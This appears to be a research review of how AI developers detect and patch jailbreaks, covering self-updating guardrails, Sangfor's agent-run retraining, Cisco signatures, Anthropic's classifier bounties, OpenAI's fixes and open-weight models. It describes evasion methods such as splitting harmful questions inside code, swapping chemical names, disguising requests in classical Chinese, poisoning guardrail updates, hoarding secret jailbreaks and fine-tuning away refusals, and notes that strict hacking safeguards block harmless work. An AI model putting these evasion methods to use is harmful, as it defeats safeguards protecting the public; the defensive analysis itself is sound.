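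These success rates are far below the 90 percent that Nasr and colleagues often reached, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers much looser budget limits and chose attacks to suit each defense. Comparisons within one study are also more reliable because researchers judge success in different ways, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that the choice of method can change conclusions about how often jailbreaks work.

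### Whether continued learning helps

In one experiment, Le and colleagues compared SED, a defense that keeps learning, with a version whose rules they froze after the first 100 harmful requests. Against an agent based on GLM-5.2, the X-Teaming attack succeeded 23.4 percent of the time without SED, 13.4 percent with the frozen version, and 9.4 percent with the version that kept learning.

Most of the improvement therefore came from rules that SED had learned early. Continued learning cut the remaining success rate by another 30 percent, but this was a single run, and the difference of four percentage points could be partly luck. Because the experiment compared learning with not learning, it supports continued updating but doesn't show how much a defender would gain by updating every hour instead of every week.

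Learning also lowered the agent's scores on harmless tasks. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a test of agents' behavior in multi-step work, the DeepSeek agent scored 66.9 percent without SED's rules, 64.7 percent with a frozen set of rules, and 63.1 percent when SED kept learning. Some of these tasks reach a legitimate goal through steps that look harmful, such as paying an investigator through a site on the dark web. The model that judges the records marked such tasks as harmful, and SED turned these false positives into rules that blocked similar harmless tasks.

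Attackers can also corrupt the updates. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker who plants about 1 percent of the training examples can make an automatically retrained guardrail block harmless requests or miss jailbreaks.

### Practicing against one attacker and meeting another

A developer can also run the loop privately, as OpenAI did with its browser agent. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker and a guardrail improve against each other in rounds. In each round, the attacker adds new strategies, and the guardrail trains on the resulting messages and on harmless messages disguised in the same ways, so that it learns to recognize harmful intent and not just the disguise. The finished guardrail caught 95 percent of unsafe messages on average across nine benchmarks and let through nearly all harmless messages on standard tests.

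The same work shows that training a model against an improving attacker can leave it vulnerable to a new one. Two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, had also trained models this way. Qi and colleagues tested their own attacker on the models those projects had released, and it succeeded more than 92 percent of the time against every one. The released models were no longer being trained, so the result doesn't show whether further updates would have protected them.

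DARWIN's guardrail may hold up better, but its 95 percent average comes from benchmarks, not from a new attacker designed to beat it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail that updates itself in production, says that common guardrail benchmarks are largely fixed. A guardrail can therefore score well on them and still miss jailbreaks invented later.

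## Updating guardrails in production

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail for its customers' chatbots. Before April 2026, staff updated it by hand. Security testers found new attacks, analysts sorted them, annotators labeled fresh examples, and engineers retrained the guardrail. Each new threat took a few days to a couple of weeks to handle, and the company handled three or four a month. A group of AI agents now does most of this work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* follows the guardrail through six updates.

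### One round at Sangfor

The agents handle two kinds of failure. Sometimes attackers put a familiar harmful request into a new form, such as classical Chinese. At other times the wording is ordinary, but nobody has taught the guardrail to block the subject, such as help with gambling. A round goes like this:

1. Sangfor's security team confirms a failure and describes it, with at least 30 examples. New jailbreaks come from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. To find new subjects, software also measures how far each live message is from the training data and groups the most unusual ones. When a group reaches 30 messages, the team decides whether it is a new kind of harm or just a harmless change in what people ask about.
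2. One agent writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak, it works out the rules of the disguise and applies them to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block classical Chinese itself. For a new subject, the harmless examples stay on that subject, such as messages that discourage gambling.
3. Another agent checks the examples and sends faulty ones back. It then runs the current guardrail on each example eight times, and keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.
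4. A third agent trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the examples kept from this round and all earlier ones. Starting from the base model means that a bad round leaves nothing behind.
5. The new guardrail has to reach an F1 score of 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it falls a little short, it gets a corrective stage of training. If it scores below 90, the agents start again with new examples, and after a second failure people take over.

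The security team spends about two hours on the first step. Writing the examples takes about five hours, checking them takes three, and training takes six, for a total of about 16 hours. Two of the six rounds also needed the corrective stage, which brought each to 24 hours. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

From April to June 2026, Sangfor had to deal with 15 new threats, and the agents closed 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language that has little written material and that the models writing the training examples handle poorly. An attacker who learned of this weakness could look for other languages like it.

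The researchers deliberately keep a person at the start of each round because a mistake in the 30 or so examples the team approves can spread to thousands of training examples. If unusual messages could start a round automatically, attackers could send a batch of them to poison the guardrail. Removing the human check would save at most two hours out of 16.

### What the updates achieved

The table shows F1 scores on messages taken mostly from Sangfor's live traffic and lists the threats in the order the guardrail learned them.

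| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Requests disguised as role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
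| Requests in mathematical notation | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

Each update fixed the threat it targeted, and later updates didn't undo the fix. Some of the improvement came from fewer false positives. The original guardrail blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play messages, and the update cut this to less than 2 percent. The new versions also scored 92 to 97 on published attacks that used the same three disguises but weren't used in training.

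However, an update did little for threats the guardrail hadn't yet learned. The score on mathematical notation rose by 11 points over five updates aimed at other threats, then by 28 points in the update aimed at it. Faster updates shortened the guardrail's exposure to each threat, but left it only slightly better prepared for the next one.

The 16 hours also cover only part of the response time. They start when the security team begins to confirm a failure, though the attack may have been working for a while by then, and they exclude the release review at the end. If an attack goes unnoticed for two weeks, cutting the remaining work from 65 hours to 16 would shorten the response time by only 12 percent.

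The researchers did not follow the attackers after each fix. They don't report whether or how soon attackers changed their methods, or whether fewer harmful messages got through overall. All the tests used fixed sets of messages, and nobody tried to get around the updated guardrail. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't learn from an attack that builds over a conversation.

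Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The authors chose which six of the 15 threats to present, and the company supplied the times for both the manual and automated processes. The authors have released their test sets, so other researchers can check the scores but not the times.

### Quick signatures and slower models

A guardrail that takes six hours to train may still take much longer to release safely, because retraining can change the model in unintended ways and make it block messages that a customer's business depends on. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites CrowdStrike's faulty update as an example of how security vendors can harm their own customers. It describes how the networking company Cisco deals with this risk by releasing two kinds of fix at different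 speeds.

The quick fix is a signature, a text pattern much like those in early antivirus programs. Every night, software collects the past day's research papers and security reports and scores each one from 0 to 5. The danger of the technique and the credibility of the source count twice as much as the models affected and the ease of the attack. Analysts review the high-scoring reports and write signatures for attacks that follow a recognizable pattern. They run each signature against a large store of past prompts to see what else it would have blocked, test it with the rest of the guardrail, and release it to customers gradually. This process can be quick because a text pattern's effects are much easier to predict than a retrained model's.

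Updating the model itself takes days to weeks. Cisco installs each new version next to the old one, which it never alters, and compares their verdicts on stored prompts. The new version then runs in shadow mode, in which it judges live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Attackers can't probe it at this stage because it doesn't block anything. If it doesn't flag too many legitimate messages, Cisco moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version ready in case of problems.

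How much a signature helps before a new model is ready depends on how soon attackers get around it. In a hypothetical example, attackers send 100 jailbreaks an hour, and a new model that stops them will be ready in 10 days. Without a signature, 24,000 get through. A signature that arrives after four hours and stops 60 percent of them cuts this to 9,840. But if the attackers reword the jailbreak two days after the signature arrives, and it no longer stops any, 21,120 get through, only 12 percent fewer than without a signature.

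Swanda and colleagues, who all work for Cisco, report no response times or success rates, so their paper is evidence of how a careful company releases updates but doesn't show how well the method works.

### Redesigning the classifiers at Anthropic

Sangfor and Cisco mostly add protection against one technique at a time. Anthropic also responded to successful attacks by redesigning its guardrail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the classifiers that keep Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the older system, one classifier read the user's message and another read the model's answer.

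Testers found two ways around Anthropic's guardrail. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and asked the model to put them together. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the answer looked harmless when the classifier checked it without the question. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that checks the question and answer together. Later versions added a first check that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. In the production version, this first check uses the model's internal activity.

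Anthropic tested each version by offering outsiders up to $25,000, and later $35,000, for a jailbreak that worked on eight forbidden questions. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if the model answered more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Test queries | Found per million queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
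|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system did better than the old one on every measure, which a defender can't achieve just by lowering the blocking threshold. But the jailbreak counts are small. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time if discoveries were random. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions, so the tests weren't identical.

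Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. These jailbreaks work across a wide range of forbidden requests, and finding them took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program can therefore miss what a more determined attacker would find.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded from their repeated updates that bugs in the software around a classifier can create a jailbreak even if the classifier itself is perfect, so each release needs testing from end to end. They also recommend regular testing by people. Automated tests make quick updates possible, but a team that relies on them alone may end up with a classifier that does well only on those tests.

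The time needed for thorough testing limits how much faster iteration can achieve. Outsiders spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. A company that released a new classifier every day couldn't test each one so thoroughly, and would have to rely on automated tests for most of them.

### OpenAI's fixes and the missing dates

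When somebody reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, builds a defense and tests again, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It also searches for universal jailbreaks automatically. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours on this for GPT-5.6 and planned to keep searching after release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company reruns old jailbreaks against new models to check that they still fail, and has a team available around the clock to deal with new ones. Its next model, Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models.

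OpenAI has also repeatedly hardened its models against prompt injection. Scores on known attacks that use search results and software tools rose from 0.42 out of 1 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Known attacks are the easiest to train against, so in August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps learning new strategies.

These documents don't give the time from a public jailbreak to its fix. In October 2025, soon after OpenAI released its Atlas browser, users were posting prompt injections that worked. Fortune (2025) reported one that hid a "copy to clipboard" command behind a button on a web page. OpenAI said it had built rapid response systems to block attack campaigns. Two months later it announced a security update for the browser's agent, but that update responded to attacks OpenAI had found internally, so the two months don't measure how long the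 clipboard trick kept working.

Another case has a reported time for breaking a model but not for fixing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided, including multi-step tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that AISI couldn't verify how well the updated safeguards worked.

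The same thing seems to have happened with the next model, GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, its system card says AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. If AISI was right, these fixes were as narrow as Sangfor's, and fixing the jailbreaks faster would mainly have led to the next one sooner.

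Mandiant and VulnCheck can calculate how quickly attackers exploit software flaws because a public catalog records when each flaw was disclosed. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. If the companies also published when each jailbreak was discovered and fixed, outsiders could measure response times for the first time.

Besides fixing jailbreaks, OpenAI relies on repeated refusals and account bans to obstruct attackers, who it argues need many successful requests to cause severe harm. Suppose a hacker needs 50 answers and each request has a 90 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. If the requests succeed or fail independently, all 50 get through about 0.5 percent of the time. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the same trick works every time, so OpenAI concentrates on finding those. A banned attacker has to get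 a new account as well as rebuild the attack, so the effect of bans depends on how cheap accounts are, as at Gmail.

Some of this protection hinders legitimate users. The hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly 10 times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but OpenAI acknowledges that they interfere with harmless work too. The company chose to start with strict safeguards and loosen them as it learned from real use. Faster iteration also lets a developer in this position correct false positives sooner.

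### How much work a jailbreak takes

If repeatedly fixing jailbreaks helps defenders, each new one should take more work to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got the older model to answer forbidden questions about biology. Finding one for the newer model took an expert more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

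The table lists these results alongside the others, but the rows aren't directly comparable because the testers, the questions and the standard for success differ.

| System | Forbidden subject | Who attacked it | Work needed for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model in AISI's comparison | Biology | AISI expert | 10 minutes |
| Newer model in AISI's comparison | Biology | AISI expert | More than 7 hours |
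| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | AISI | 6 hours |
| Anthropic, two separate classifiers | Weapons | Bounty participants | 27 hours on average (four found) |
| Anthropic, one combined classifier | Weapons | Bounty participants | 100 hours (one found) |
| Anthropic, production system | Weapons | Bounty participants | None found in 1,736 hours |

The 40-fold increase is partly due to a difference between the two tasks. On the older model, the expert used a public jailbreak, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. On the newer model, the expert had to invent one. Patching still has a real benefit, since blocking every public jailbreak forces attackers to develop new ones. But a defender can make this gain only once, and it doesn't show that each further round of fixes will make the next jailbreak harder.

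Money and design could also explain much of the increase. AISI credits extra safety training and real-time monitoring as well as greater efforts to find and quickly fix jailbreaks, but its comparison can't separate their effects. Data from a public competition largely rule out greater capability as the sole explanation, since capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

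Companies have also concentrated on a few subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher who leads jailbreak testing at AISI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biology but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times also vary widely between companies' models, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A comparison of two models can therefore show rapid progress or almost none, depending on which models and subject the tester picks.

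Davies calls hours of work a rough measure, and automation is making it rougher. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might work fewer hours and spend more on computing, so the hours could fall even if the defenses had improved. The hours could also fall as attackers gain experience. Davies says his team has responded to each improvement in defenses with more sophisticated attacks, so a model that takes seven hours today might have taken the less experienced team of two years ago much longer.

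How much an attacker gains from those hours also depends on how long the jailbreak lasts. If seven hours of work produce a jailbreak that works for 30 days, each hour of work gives the attacker about 100 hours of access, compared with about three and a half if the developer fixes it within a day. If the attacker shares the jailbreak with 99 others before the fix, each person's share of the work falls to about four minutes.

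## Models that cannot be patched and harms that happen once

A developer can fix a jailbreak only in the copies of a model that it controls. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model privately, so attackers can keep using the old version even after the developer releases a safer one.

### What a developer gives up on release

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, screen requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that developers lose these options permanently once the weights are public. They also lose their best source of new jailbreaks to train a guardrail on, because the conversations take place on other people's computers.

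Refusal training stays in the model, but anyone who has the parameters can often reverse it easily by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance. In the profit formula, the attacker pays once to remove the safeguards and has no rebuild cost, because the developer cannot patch that copy.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with possible harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

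Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, can write complete exploits without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with the other tests.

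### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text.

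The filtered models resisted retraining more than 10 times as well as models with existing safeguards that developers add after the main training, and the filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities. An attacker needs a lot of specialized text and computing time to retrain a filtered model, but only has to do it once, because the attacker can then share the retrained model.

The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore does more to stop people who lack the information than people who have the right documents and need help understanding them. The models were also small. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many. A model of that size may be better at working out what the filter removed.

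Filtering also requires the developer to choose the subjects before training begins, and the developer can't correct an omission in copies that people have already downloaded.

Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

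| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released version did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, at hacking three simulated networks AISI built.

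This is a weaker test of filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the main training on text. So Moonshot probably did its filtering in that stage, after the model had already learned a good deal about hacking.

### How far open models lag behind

Closed models are still ahead, so patching them can keep their newest abilities away from attackers for a while. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the overall lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score on a general index. The lag was 93 days on December 3, 2026, up from 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out a month earlier, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears.

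For hacking, the research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart warn in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The last column's lags for CAISI and for AISI's December test come from the models' release dates.

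| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |

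The sources differ on whether open models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability, probably because they use different tests and compare different models. All their estimates of the lag fall between three and seven months. They measure it from a closed model's public release, so the lag behind models that companies keep private is longer.

Faster patching of a closed model can reduce misuse only until an open model catches up. In a hypothetical example, someone finds a universal jailbreak for a closed model every 30 days, and an open model catches up after 180 days. Attackers can misuse the closed model on 42 of those days if each fix takes seven days, but on only six if each fix takes one day. The faster fixes prevent 36 days of misuse, but from day 181 attackers can get the same help from the open model every day. If the open model were released about five weeks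 earlier, the gain from faster fixes would be lost.

Closed models keep improving too, so they can always do some things that open models can't, and patching continues to protect those abilities from misuse. That protection is valuable if the newest abilities are the most dangerous, but much less so once open models are good enough for a particular crime, because a criminal who can already write a working exploit with an open model may have little use for a better one.

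AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic used it this way with Project Glasswing, whose partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview before similarly capable models became available to attackers. Customers still had to install the fixes.

Some researchers think the danger from open models is exaggerated. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He thought that even a leak of the Mythos weights in April would have accelerated existing risks rather than caused a sudden jump. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but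 says he is nervous about it and is not a cybersecurity expert. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal with a Firefox exploit, for example, still has to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

Britain's NCSC reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks. The increase began in September, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. The timing alone can't show how much the open model contributed, because attackers and defenders were also getting better closed models.

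### When one failure is enough

Even when a developer can patch a model at once, the patch may come too late. Peng and colleagues name four conditions that determine how well rapid response limits misuse. The developer must notice new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, and must build, test and release a fix quickly. The fix must work against the variations that attackers will try next. Each failure must also do little harm, so that the developer has time to respond before serious damage builds up.

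Developers can work on the first three conditions but have much less control over the fourth, which depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Much depends on whether the attacker needs a long series of answers or only a few.

Suppose a criminal needs 200 exchanges with a jailbroken model, spread over 10 days. If the developer fixes each jailbreak after a day, the criminal completes about 20 exchanges per jailbreak and needs 10 jailbreaks in total. If each takes seven hours to find, about what AISI's expert needed for the newer of its two models, the criminal would spend 70 hours on jailbreaks alone.

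If the criminal needs only one exchange, no response is fast enough to stop the misuse. A fix that takes 24 hours also comes too late if an AI agent can carry out all 200 exchanges in two hours. Rapid response can therefore become too slow to stop a misuse it could once have stopped, because the attacker has become faster.

Fast fixes still prevent repeats. If 100 people each plan to use the same public jailbreak once, at random times over 100 days, a fix one day after the first use lets about two of them succeed. That is an excellent result if they want help writing spam, but if each success could help someone kill thousands of people, two are far too many and the defense has to work the first time.

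Patching a jailbreak does not take back instructions for a weapon that someone has already obtained, but that person usually still has to buy materials and do the work before they can attack. A developer that recognizes the harmful answer afterward could still alert the police, but only if it can find out who the user is.

### Jailbreaks that attackers keep secret

Rapid response also depends on somebody using the jailbreak where the developer can see it. An attacker who finds one can keep it secret until it is needed. In the meantime, the developer sees no harmful answers and has nothing to respond to. Such secrecy can last for months, as it did in many of the zero-day attacks Bilge and Dumitras found.

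The developer may still find the same trick through its own testing, or outsiders may report it, so a patient attacker would look for an unusual trick that nobody else is likely to report.

Routine updates can also break a secret jailbreak by accident. If each monthly update has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the jailbreak has a 53 percent chance of still working after six months. If the developer updates twice a month, with the same chance per update, that falls to 28 percent. Even then, an attacker who has saved five unrelated jailbreaks has an 81 percent chance that at least one still works.

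The 10 percent figure may be too favorable to the defender. At Sangfor, updates did little against threats they weren't aimed at. But the attacker can't be sure a saved jailbreak still works without trying it, and each trial gives the developer a chance to notice. Nobody knows how many secret jailbreaks exist, since the developer can count only those that someone has used or reported.

### Defenses that do not depend on a quick fix

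One answer to these problems is staged access, in which a developer gives a powerful model to trusted users before anyone else. People outside that group can't misuse the model early, even if they have a jailbreak. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. This was a short head start, since many organizations take more than two weeks to install a patch.

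Identity checks can keep working for as long as the developer controls the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration reduces the number of people who can try a jailbreak. It also makes a ban harder to get around and gives investigators a name if the developer discovers misuse later. It does less against an attacker who steals a registered user's login or works for a registered organization, and it burdens honest researchers who need the model.

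Monitoring across accounts helps when the attacker needs many answers. A criminal who divides 200 exchanges among 20 accounts sends only 10 from each, so each account may look harmless on its own. A developer who can link the accounts through payment details, network addresses or similar wording sees all 200. Linking accounts can't stop a misuse that takes only one exchange. Unless companies share data, it can also miss a criminal who spreads the work across several companies' models.

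None of these measures works on a model that people have already downloaded, so protection has to come from outside the model. A company that makes DNA to order can check what its customers are buying, and a well-secured network can resist an exploit no matter which model wrote it. AISI therefore repeats the NCSC's advice to invest in basic security and use AI to strengthen defenses. Open models can also help, because defenders who were never invited into a program like Glasswing can use them.

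Response time still matters for the software that attackers target, and open-weight models have made it more important. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's public code before users receive the update. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, but Firefox's developers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.
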